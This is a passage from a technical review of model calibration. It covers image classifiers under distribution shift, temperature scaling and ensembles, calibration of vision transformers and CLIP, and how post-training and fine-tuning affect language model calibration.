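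On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy and calibration both got worse with severity for every method. These are the median ECEs over the corrupted test sets, and the upper quartiles, which a quarter of the corrupted sets exceeded:

| Method | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 upper quartile | ImageNet median | ImageNet upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
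| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Variational inference | 6.4% | 18.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Last-layer variational inference | 13.5% | 27.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling still helped on these images, but less as the damage increased. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the median ECE by about 60% and the upper quartile by less than 40%. The last-layer methods did no better than a single network there, so a Bayesian last layer can limit confidence far from the training data without helping much closer to it.

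A temperature fitted on clean data can leave a network overconfident on shifted inputs. For the two-class network with a margin of 6, a temperature of 2.04 lowers confidence on clean data to 95%, which matches its accuracy. Suppose blur halves the margin to 3 and reduces accuracy to 60%. Scaling then lowers confidence from 95% to 81%, which is still 21 points too high. The blurred images would need a temperature of 7.4, which can't be determined from clean validation data.

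An ensemble, by contrast, can lower its confidence on shifted inputs without refitting, because its members probably disagree more often on damaged images. Ovadia and colleagues also trained single networks with twice as many filters and found no improvement at medium and high severities, so extra capacity alone did not explain the ensembles' advantage. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit. But Abe and colleagues later found no such advantage over single networks that were equally well calibrated on ordinary data.

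Variational inference, rather than the ensemble, held up best on the rotated and displaced digits, although it was the least accurate method on ordinary digits. On the advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the single network's median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%. The median was 10.0% for the ensemble and 8.5% for dropout. The ensemble still had a better Brier score than the single network, mainly because the score's calibration component was lower. ECE and this component therefore rank the calibration of the two models in opposite orders.

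Inputs from unknown classes remained difficult for every method. Most networks trained on MNIST digits made high-confidence predictions on images of letters. In a test with bacterial DNA, classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria were tested on sequences from those classes and 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

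### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer pretrained networks still have this problem. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into features, on four satellite and aerial classification tasks. Eight had been pretrained on images of the Earth and seven on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The researchers kept each encoder fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top of it. They then simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity.

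On clean images, both pretrained groups were about 84% accurate, with ECEs between 3% and 4%. Under cloud of severity 3, accuracy averaged over all 16 encoders fell to 34%, and at severity 5 to 15%. A temperature fitted on 400 clean images made practically no difference at severity 3:

| Pretraining | ECE under cloud | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Images of the Earth | 40.0% | 40.3% |
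| Ordinary photographs | 24.1% | 25.1% |

Temperature scaling helped the 2019 CIFAR-10 networks more than it helped the linear classifiers in the satellite study. The CIFAR-10 networks were already overconfident on clean images, so their fitted temperature lowered confidence on all inputs. The linear classifiers were nearly calibrated to begin with, so their temperatures were probably close to 1, which left the predictions on cloudy images almost unchanged.

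Ensembles of five linear classifiers only partly improved calibration at severity 3, and for one encoder the ensemble worsened it at severity 5. All five classifiers used the same fixed features, so their predictions could not vary as much as those of networks trained separately from the start. A Gaussian-process classifier, which averages over many functions instead of using one, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 3.6% to 10.8%.

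The encoders' ranking by ECE on clean images also had almost no correlation with their ranking under cloud, so clean results were a poor guide to choosing an encoder. As severity increased, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions stopped improving the accuracy of the rest, because many of the errors were confident ones.

It is uncertain why the encoders pretrained on images of the Earth became more overconfident. Lehmann and colleagues found that these encoders' features changed less under corruption, although they lost just as much of the information needed for the task. This could explain the overconfidence, since a classifier's confidence will change little if its input features barely change. However, the evidence is correlational, and one encoder, Panopticon, had features that changed just as little but was the least overconfident of all. The two groups of encoders also differed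 in architecture and in the image distortions used during pretraining.

The cloud and noise were synthetic, but real shifts cause similar problems. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks in which the test images came, for example, from a different scanner, staining procedure or location. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and a control experiment indicated that this was due to the pretraining, not model size. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) also reports that recalibration sometimes made networks' calibration worse under severe corruption.

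Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most reliable remedy for single networks was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the data used for fitting the temperature. About one texture for every ten ordinary validation images worked well, even for medical scans. The textures probably help by raising the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on all inputs. This would also explain why calibration on ordinary test images often got worse, and why the method harmed ensembles, whose averaging already lowers confidence.

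CLIP classifies images by comparing them with written class names, so it can also handle classes it was not tuned on. Prompt tuning adapts it by learning a few artificial words that precede each name. According to Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, this makes CLIP underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new ones. With the tuning method CoOp, the ECE on new classes rose from 4.4% to 12.5%, averaged over 11 data sets. No single temperature can correct both errors. With another tuning method, MaPLe, temperature scaling lowered the ECE on the tuned classes from 3.2% to 2.9% but raised it on new ones from 5.8% to 7.3%.

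### Recalibrating with unlabelled data

A small set of labelled examples from the new setting would solve much of the problem, because it is enough to fit a temperature. But often only unlabelled inputs are available. These show how the inputs have changed but not how often the network is wrong, so every method that relies on them needs an assumption about the labels.

One common assumption is covariate shift: the distribution of inputs changes from $p(x)$ to $q(x)$, while the class probabilities for any given input stay the same. The expected loss in the new setting then equals a weighted loss in the old one:

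$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\ell_T(X,Y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[w(X)\,\ell_T(X,Y)\bigr], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $\ell_T$ is the cross-entropy at temperature $T$. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) builds on such weights. To estimate them, *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it sees equal numbers of both and gives an input a probability $d$ of being new, the weight is $d/(1-d)$.

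Suppose a held-out set contains 900 clear photographs and 100 foggy ones, but half the photographs in the new setting are foggy. To match the new mix, each clear photograph gets a weight of 0.56 and each foggy one a weight of 5. The temperature fitted with these weights suits the new setting, but the 100 foggy photographs have the same total weight as the 900 clear ones. By a standard measure of effective sample size, the weighted set is equivalent to about 360 unweighted examples.

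If the held-out set contained no fog, no weighting could make up for its absence. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states the two requirements for weighting to work: the labels must depend on the inputs in the same way as before, and the old data must cover every kind of input that occurs in the new setting. The first fails if, for example, doctors at a new hospital diagnose the same scan differently. Heavy simulated cloud violates the second, because no clean image looks like a completely clouded one.

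Label shift is the opposite assumption. The classes become more or less common, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. Bayes' rule then gives the corrected probabilities:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}.$$

If half the patients in the training data had a disease but only 10% have it in use, a predicted probability of 80% should become 31%. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it can't move a prediction from above 50% to below it. The new class frequencies must be estimated from unlabelled inputs, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that this update depends on accurate probabilities from the original classifier. *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) also requires every class in the new setting to have occurred in the old one, since otherwise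 the ratio of new to old class frequencies is undefined.

Choosing the wrong assumption about why the data changed can make calibration worse. If a hospital starts seeing more scans that look diseased, the disease may have become more common or a new scanner may be producing darker images, and the scans alone aren't enough to tell which.

Some methods raise the temperature for inputs that look unusual instead of estimating the new distribution. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) does this for 3D object detection. It estimates how common an object's features were in the training data, adjusts the temperature accordingly, and limits the adjustment so that it doesn't overcorrect extreme inputs. This works only if unusual features are associated with errors. Roschewitz and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind, based on distances between features. It improved calibration substantially on mammograms,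 had little effect on several other tasks, and made calibration worse on tissue slides when combined with some recalibration methods.

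## Vision transformers and other later image models

Many image networks released since about 2020 are better calibrated than the networks of 2017 on both ordinary and shifted images, and some are underconfident. Minderer and colleagues documented the improvement in 2021. They published measurements for 180 models from 16 families, each tested on ImageNet's ordinary test images and 78 shifted versions of them.

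### The 2021 measurements

Their main comparison included BiT, a family of large ResNets, and two families without the usual convolutional layers, vision transformers (ViT) and MLP-Mixers. All three were pretrained on large labelled image collections, then fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet. The other families were SimCLR (ResNets pretrained without labels), ResNeXt-WSL (convolutional networks pretrained to predict the hashtags of social media photographs), CLIP and the 2012 network AlexNet.

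ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the ImageNet networks from the 2017 study. CLIP, which wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels, was well calibrated for its accuracy.

Minderer and colleagues then fitted a temperature for each network on 10,000 images and measured the ECE on another 40,000. The three leading families had overlapped before scaling but separated after it. At the same accuracy, ViT had a lower ECE than BiT, and BiT had a lower ECE than SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL. BiT's results after scaling agreed with those of the 2017 ResNets after scaling, so BiT's advantage over the older ResNets came mostly from the overall scale of its logits, which a temperature can correct.

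Some of the remaining differences are small. The study used 100 bins with 400 images each, so even a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of roughly 1% by chance. But the families ranked similarly on cross-entropy and the Brier score, which need no bins, even after adjustment for accuracy.

### Model size and pretraining

Within most model families, larger networks had a slightly higher ECE on ordinary images. For example, one vision transformer had an error of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0%, while a larger one had an error of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%. The exception was ResNeXt-WSL, whose larger networks were more accurate and better calibrated.

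Minderer and colleagues tested which network of such a pair is more useful by considering a user who can either accept a prediction or reject it for a fixed penalty, for example by sending a scan to a doctor. The larger transformer gave a lower total penalty at every setting they tried, because its gain in accuracy far outweighed its loss of 0.7 points in calibration.

More pretraining data made BiT networks more accurate but had no consistent effect on their calibration. These are the ECEs of two of them after temperature scaling:

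| Network | Pretrained on 1.3 million images | 12.8 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers | 1.85% | 1.82% | 1.85% |
| 101 layers, three times as wide | 2.72% | 3.11% | 2.36% |

Longer pretraining lowered the larger network's error from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE slightly, from 1.9% to 2.8%. These results don't rule out the generalization-gap account, because every BiT network finished its training on the same ImageNet images, regardless of how much data it was pretrained on.

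### Under distribution shift

As Minderer and colleagues corrupted the test images more severely, accuracy fell in every model family and ECE generally rose, but it rose more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the others. The effect of size also reversed under strong corruption, with larger networks in most families having lower ECE, especially after temperature scaling.

Model families ranked in much the same order of calibration on three sets of real images: ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected like the original; ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the classes; and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that a 50-layer ResNet misclassifies. Calibration on ordinary images was thus a useful guide to calibration under shift when comparing families, although it had been a poor guide when comparing remedies in the 2019 benchmark. Because of how its images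 were selected, ImageNet-A is somewhat biased against networks similar to that ResNet.

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, found the same reversal in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers. The ECE on ordinary ImageNet images rose from 2.1% in the smallest version (29 million parameters) to 3.1% in the largest (350 million), while the ECE on ImageNet-R fell from 7.3% to 2.3%.

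### Is architecture the cause?

Minderer and colleagues inferred that architecture is a major determinant of calibration, because neither model size nor the amount of pretraining explained the differences between model families. They speculated that the important feature might be the spatial bias of convolutions, which process each small neighbourhood of an image in the same way. Later work sometimes states this as a finding. For example, *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) credits the study with showing that vision transformers are "inherently better calibrated" than convolutional networks.

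The comparison can't establish that, because the families differ in other ways. ViT and MLP-Mixer use layer normalization, while BiT uses group normalization. The families also differ in their optimizers, regularization and fine-tuning schedules. The study varied the length of pretraining but not the length of fine-tuning. Longer or shorter fine-tuning could affect how closely a network fits the ImageNet labels, and so how large its logits become.

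Vishniakov and colleagues found that a ConvNeXt was better calibrated than a vision transformer of about the same size. Both were 85.5% accurate and had the same pretraining data, but the ECE was 2.5% for ConvNeXt and 4.3% for the transformer. ConvNeXt also had the lower ECE at the three other sizes they compared. Their transformer was DeiT III, which has the original ViT's architecture but a newer training recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

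In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) measured ECEs of 1.4% and 1.8% for two original ViTs, 2.3% to 2.9% for three ConvNeXts, and 5.5% and 8.4% for two Swin transformers. Swin also uses attention, the mechanism by which transformers relate patches to one another, but only within small windows. The convolutional ConvNeXts were worse calibrated than the ViTs but better calibrated than the Swin transformers, so using attention instead of convolutions is not enough for good calibration.

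The largest comparison also suggests that calibration depends on training. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) evaluated 523 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. The best calibrated were vision transformers from a few training recipes, including the original one, and a tiny model had the lowest ECE, at 0.54%. Vision transformers from other recipes did not stand out, even when those recipes used similar amounts of data and strong augmentation. Galil and colleagues compared the training settings but found no clear explanation for the difference, and they thought augmentation was an unlikely one.

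They also found almost no overall correlation between a network's size and its ECE. Within families the correlation was often strong, but its direction varied. Larger networks were worse calibrated in DLA, a convolutional family, and better calibrated in XCiT, a transformer family. So the slight worsening with size that Minderer and colleagues saw in most of their families is not a general rule.

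### Underconfident networks

The ECE doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, therefore kept the sign of the difference between confidence and accuracy when they examined 13 pretrained ImageNet networks. Nine were underconfident overall. They included the transformers Swin (ECE 8.7%), DeiT, a predecessor of DeiT III (6.4%), and BEiT (5.7%). The two worst were the convolutional networks EfficientNet (14.5%) and ConvMixer (17.4%). The original ViT and three older convolutional networks were slightly overconfident.

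In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Achim Hekler, Lukas Kuhn and Florian Buettner compared three older networks (ResNet-50, ViT and Swin) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). BEiT and EVA are transformers whose pretraining consists of filling in hidden parts of images. All three newer networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images, and in this small group the more accurate networks tended to be worse calibrated:

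| Network | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| ViT | 81.8% | 3.8% | 2.1% |

If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was only about 77%. Scaling with a single temperature corrected most of the underconfidence, and ConvNeXt then had a lower ECE than the temperature-scaled ViT. On ordinary images, isotonic regression and a method that fits smooth curves to the probabilities did better than temperature scaling.

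### When shift improves the ECE

Distribution shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy. This increases the calibration error of an overconfident network but initially reduces that of an underconfident one. Hekler and colleagues found this pattern when they applied 19 types of corruption at five severities. The ECE of the older networks rose with severity, while that of the newer networks fell, even though their accuracy fell too. On ImageNet-V2, the ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

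Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence that had offset the overconfidence caused by distribution shift. Suppose a two-class network has 85% confidence and 94% accuracy on ordinary images. Scaling with a fitted temperature of 0.63 raises its confidence to 94%. On very noisy images, its confidence is 75% before scaling and its accuracy is 72%, so it is only 3 points overconfident. Scaling raises its confidence on these images to 85%, which makes it 13 points overconfident.

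On corrupted images, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at severity 4 and 3.4 points at severity 5. It also worsened EVA's calibration on ImageNet-V2, where the shift is mild. Recalibration improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but not on the much harder ImageNet-A. On both data sets, the newer networks still had a lower ECE than the older ones after recalibration, so initial underconfidence doesn't explain all of their advantage.

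Minderer and colleagues had already seen ECE fall as the shift became more severe in one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which was strongly underconfident on ordinary images. They didn't count this as better calibration, because such a network is well calibrated at one level of shift and miscalibrated at weaker ones. After temperature scaling, the family's ECE rose with severity, as it did in every other family.

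Pretraining probably accounts for some of the newer networks' robustness. Pinto and colleagues compared ConvNeXt and Swin networks with and without pretraining on the full ImageNet collection, which has about 14 million images in 21,000 classes:

| Network | Pretraining | ECE, ordinary images | ECE, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | No | 3.3% | 22.6% |
| ConvNeXt | Yes | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| Swin | No | 5.1% | 20.4% |
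| Swin | Yes | 8.5% | 8.6% |

On ordinary images, pretraining slightly improved ConvNeXt's calibration but worsened Swin's. Minderer and colleagues saw a similarly inconsistent effect in BiT. On ImageNet-A, pretraining cut both networks' ECE by more than half and raised ConvNeXt's accuracy from 36% to 53%, which reduced how far its confidence could exceed its accuracy.

### Label smoothing and mixed images

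Training on soft labels is a likely cause of the underconfidence. The published recipes for DeiT, Swin and ConvNeXt use label smoothing, mixup and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels.

Two experiments changed the labels while keeping the architecture fixed. Minderer and colleagues advised against label smoothing based on tests of EfficientNets on corrupted images. Smoothing lowered confidence, and the best amount depended on the severity of the corruption, but after temperature scaling, training without smoothing was best at every severity. Ao and colleagues compared 50-layer ResNets on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The network trained with ordinary cross-entropy was overconfident, while the one trained with label smoothing was underconfident. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered the ECE from 6.5% to 2.8%, but the network remained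 overconfident overall.

These experiments show that soft labels can produce underconfidence, but they do not show how much of the underconfidence in ConvNeXt, BEiT or EVA comes from soft labels. The networks in *Beyond Overconfidence* differ in architecture, pretraining, augmentation and regularization, and Hekler and colleagues say they did not separate these causes. Separating them would require training large networks many times, changing one factor in each run.

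Soft labels can improve calibration when they come from another network, as in distillation. These labels can put most of the probability on one class for clear images and spread it over several for ambiguous ones. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in whether their training included distillation. Distillation usually improved the ECE, and by more than pretraining on a larger data set or any other method they compared. The distilled networks were often better calibrated than the networks that produced their labels. Galil and colleagues did not establish why distillation helped. Label smoothing softens every label by the same amount, which may be why its benefit disappears after temperature scaling.

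### How far the two studies disagree

Hekler and colleagues' 2025 study mostly examined different networks from the 2021 study, although they present their results as contradicting it. ViT was fairly well calibrated in both. The 2021 study did not include ConvNeXt, BEiT or EVA. Its only family trained with label smoothing, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was underconfident, and its calibration improved under distribution shift. The newer networks showed the same pattern in 2025. The simplest explanation is that the newer networks were trained with different recipes, which lowered their confidence too far.

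The size of ConvNeXt's underconfidence is less certain, because published measurements of networks with the same architecture differ widely:

| Architecture | Measured by | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Pinto and colleagues | 78.0% | 1.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Hekler and colleagues | 81.8% | 3.8% |
| ViT-B/16, DeiT III recipe | Vishniakov and colleagues | 85.5% | 4.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Vishniakov and colleagues | 85.5% | 2.5% |
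| ConvNeXt-B | Pinto and colleagues | 85.5% | 2.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Hekler and colleagues | 86.2% | 9.4% |

All three ConvNeXts were pretrained on the full ImageNet collection and fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes, yet one had more than three times the ECE of the others. The choice of bins can't explain the difference. Hekler and colleagues used bins with equal numbers of images, but Pinto and colleagues also computed the error that way and got 2.8%. The higher accuracy in the last row suggests that the trained weights were different or that the test images were prepared differently.

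Image preparation alone can change the ECE considerably. Pinto and colleagues first resized and cropped all test images in one standard way, then switched to the settings recommended for each network. For the largest BiT network, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 84.5% and the ECE fell from 9.4% to 6.3%. The ECE roughly halved for most of the other BiT networks, while results for the other families hardly changed. Anyone comparing the networks only under the standard settings would have attributed errors caused by the test procedure to BiT's architecture.

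The effect of temperature scaling also varies between versions of the same architecture. Hekler and colleagues found that it barely improved Swin's ECE, and suggested that something in Swin's design might limit recalibration. But Ao and colleagues lowered the ECE of another Swin from 8.7% to 2.1% with a single temperature, so the limit probably comes from how Hekler and colleagues' network was built or trained, not from the overall design.

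### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned four of the architectures on medical images: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, and retinal scans. ResNet and ConvNeXt were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT on all four data sets. These results count against the idea that removing convolutions generally improves calibration. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutions suit medical images because the signs of disease are often small, local patterns, but they did not test this explanation.

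The breast data set contains only 780 images, so its test set is too small for a precise ECE estimate. The retina data set has more than 109,000 images, so its result is more reliable. Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most dependable recalibration methods on these data, although more flexible methods had done better on ImageNet. Recalibration helped less on three of the four data sets than it had on ImageNet.

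When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin photographs, the ECE rose along with the classification error for all four networks. On ImageNet, corruption had unusually lowered the ECE of ConvNeXt and BEiT. Since their architectures were essentially the same in both experiments, the researchers attribute that drop to training, particularly pretraining on large numbers of similar images. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE on the corrupted skin photographs, well below ResNet's, so the newer convolutional network kept some of its advantage.

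### Vision-language models

CLIP's calibration also depends on how it was trained. Galil and colleagues found that CLIP models were generally well calibrated for their size. The best one, with an added linear classifier trained on ImageNet, had an ECE of 1.3% and was better calibrated than 96% of the networks in their study. Vishniakov and colleagues tested CLIP models that other researchers had trained on public data. Two models trained on 400 million image-text pairs were clearly overconfident, with ECEs of 7.3% and 8.5%. Four larger models trained on two billion pairs had ECEs between 1.7% and 3.1%. Because the two groups differed in both model size and training data, either could explain the difference in calibration. On ImageNet-R, even the four larger models had ECEs of 8% to 10%.

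CLIP obtains its probabilities in an unusual way. It computes the similarity $s_k$ between an image and the text for each class $k$, multiplies it by a number $\tau$ and applies the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\tau s_k}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}.$$

The multiplier is the inverse of a temperature, and CLIP learns it while training to match images to captions, not to classify them. When the multiplier $\tau$ is 100, a typical value, two classes with similarities of 0.28 and 0.26 get probabilities of 88% and 12%. Small changes in the text representations can therefore change confidence greatly.

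Prompt tuning of CLIP changes only the text, yet it has a large effect on calibration. Sharifdeen and colleagues found that tuning narrowed the margins on the tuned classes, which led to underconfidence, and widened them on new classes, which led to overconfidence. A penalty that encourages large, consistent margins can correct the underconfidence, but used alone it can worsen calibration on new classes, because it also widens the margin when the top class is wrong. They therefore added a second penalty that keeps the average and spread of the text representations close to those of the original CLIP. Together, the penalties lowered the ECE on both groups of classes.

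According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the calibration of models that answer questions about images in free text has been studied substantially less than that of classifiers. The paper cites earlier work in which GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision were persistently overconfident, and other work in which models stated nearly 100% confidence in objects that were not in the image. Those percentages were part of the generated text, so they are not directly comparable with an image classifier's softmax probabilities.

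## Language models before and after fine-tuning

A language model that writes a percentage in its answer also has softmax probabilities, which are a separate quantity. At each step it acts as a classifier. The input is the text so far, and the classes are the tokens that could come next. Pretraining minimizes the same cross-entropy as in image classification, summed over the tokens of a text $z$ that follows a prompt $x$:

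$$-\log p(z \mid x) = -\sum_{i} \log p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})$$

The main difference between language models and image classifiers is in the training data. Guo and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet was trained on each CIFAR-100 image more than 250 times. A language model is trained on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, which keeps the training loss close to the test loss. The model also can't fit new text perfectly, because the same opening words continue in different ways, so its logits don't grow unchecked.

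Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models watch the test loss and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often continue training while the test loss gets worse.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short argument for why pretraining should leave little miscalibration. Let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model $\hat p$ gives a probability above some threshold. Multiply all those probabilities by a number $s$ and rescale so that everything sums to one. At $s = 1$, the loss changes with $s$ at the rate

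$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds} = \hat p(A) - p(A),$$

where $p(A)$ is the share of real texts in $A$. If the model puts 70% of its probability on $A$ but only 60% of real texts belong there, setting $s = 0.64$ corrects the share and lowers the loss by 0.023. At a local minimum no such gain remains, provided the model can implement the rescaling. The argument covers a single threshold, so it guarantees less than a low ECE would.

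Calibration doesn't prevent false statements. A model without information about someone's birthday is calibrated if it spreads its probability over all 365 dates, but whichever date it writes is almost certainly wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of them that occur exactly once in its training data.

### Multiple-choice questions before and after post-training

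Multiple-choice questions are the simplest test of calibration because the model's prediction is a single token, the letter of the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used part of MMLU, a collection of questions from 57 subjects. The pretrained model's reliability diagram followed the diagonal closely, but calibration was significantly worse after post-training. This stage turns a text predictor into an assistant, and for GPT-4 it included reinforcement learning from human feedback. The two versions had the same average score on multiple-choice exam questions, so a change in accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference in calibration.

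Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same pattern in newer open models. They tested the post-trained versions both with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The last three columns are ECEs on MMLU:

| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, post-trained with template | Pretrained | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained with template |
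|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% |

Post-training itself added 13.1 points to the ECE on average, and the template added another 2.7. The ECE of the post-trained Gemma 3 4B is about as high as its error rate, so the model probably gave nearly all its answers close to 100% confidence. In each family, calibration worsened more in the smaller model, partly because it makes more errors, which leaves more room for overconfidence.

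Companies combine several kinds of training in this stage, so a comparison of released models can't identify which kind does the damage.

### Calibration over meanings

Most questions put to a language model have no lettered options. The answers "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, but the model gives each wording its own probability. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define calibration over meanings. A function $B$ assigns every possible answer $z$ to a class, and the probability of class $k$ is the total probability of its wordings:

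$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The model's confidence is the largest probability in $\pi_x$, its distribution over classes of answers, and its prediction is correct if the most probable class matches the true answer. In practice, $\pi_x$ is estimated by sampling 50 answers and grouping them by meaning, with simple text rules or another language model. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, the confidence is 70%.

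Pretraining never groups answers by meaning, so it isn't obvious that these confidences should be calibrated. The theoretical argument has three steps:

1. **Miscalibration leaves a gain.** If the model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, it can lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every wording in the top class by 0.64, the same correction as in the earlier example. This extends the equivalence between calibration and local optimality to whole answers.
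2. **Training takes easy gains.** They assume that pretraining has already made every improvement that is easy to learn.
3. **The gain is easy if the model can predict its own answer.** A language model can change the probability of a whole answer only through its next-token probabilities. To multiply the top class by $e^{\tau}$, it must use

$$\tilde p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl[1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,g_i\bigr],$$

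where $g_i$ is the probability that an answer continuing with token $z_i$ will end up in the top class. Given the values of $g$, a small circuit on top of the model is enough for this calculation. The difficult part is computing $g$, starting before the first token.

The second step is not fully proved, but the argument makes a testable prediction. A pretrained model should be calibrated on questions for which it can estimate the distribution of its own answers in advance, even if it cannot identify the correct answer.

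### Where calibration over meanings holds and where it breaks

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two data sets contained trivia and other factual questions. Two others contained mathematics problems, one at grade-school level and one mainly at competition level. The prompts asked for a short answer, a full sentence, or a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

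Nearly all the pretrained models, including those with less than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier work on multiple-choice questions had suggested that larger models are better calibrated. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), for example, found that on medical licensing questions, 93% of the answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were correct, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

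Chain-of-thought prompts broke the calibration of pretrained models on mathematics, making them underconfident. The theory predicted the loss of calibration, because a model usually can't anticipate the result of a long calculation. On the grade-school problems, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples agreed on it. If 30 of the 50 agree, the confidence is 60% although the accuracy is near 100%.

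To test the explanation more directly, they trained small add-on modules for five Qwen2.5 models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of answers each model would give. Calibration error was low where this prediction succeeded and higher where it failed. Most of the failures involved chain-of-thought prompts, however, so the 15 data points can't fully separate predictability from other effects of reasoning.

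Strictly, the theory covers only questions distributed like the training data. For instance, Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

Post-trained models were often miscalibrated with all three kinds of prompt, usually because they were overconfident. Two causes could explain this, and they call for different remedies.

### Repeated passes over small data sets

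Supervised fine-tuning still minimizes cross-entropy, but on example questions and answers. The loss remains strictly proper, but developers often make several passes over a few thousand examples, which recreates the training conditions of the 2017 image networks. According to Berta and colleagues, well-calibrated pretrained models tend to lose their calibration because they overfit during these repeated passes.

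In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens in Llama 3 8B. They sorted the training questions in OpenBookQA, a science data set, into familiar ones that the model could already answer and unfamiliar ones that it couldn't. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized mixtures with different proportions of the two. When all the questions were familiar, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. Accuracy and confidence rose together when all the questions were unfamiliar. Calibration got worse as the share of familiar questions increased, which is consistent with the explanation that logits keep growing on examples a model already gets right.

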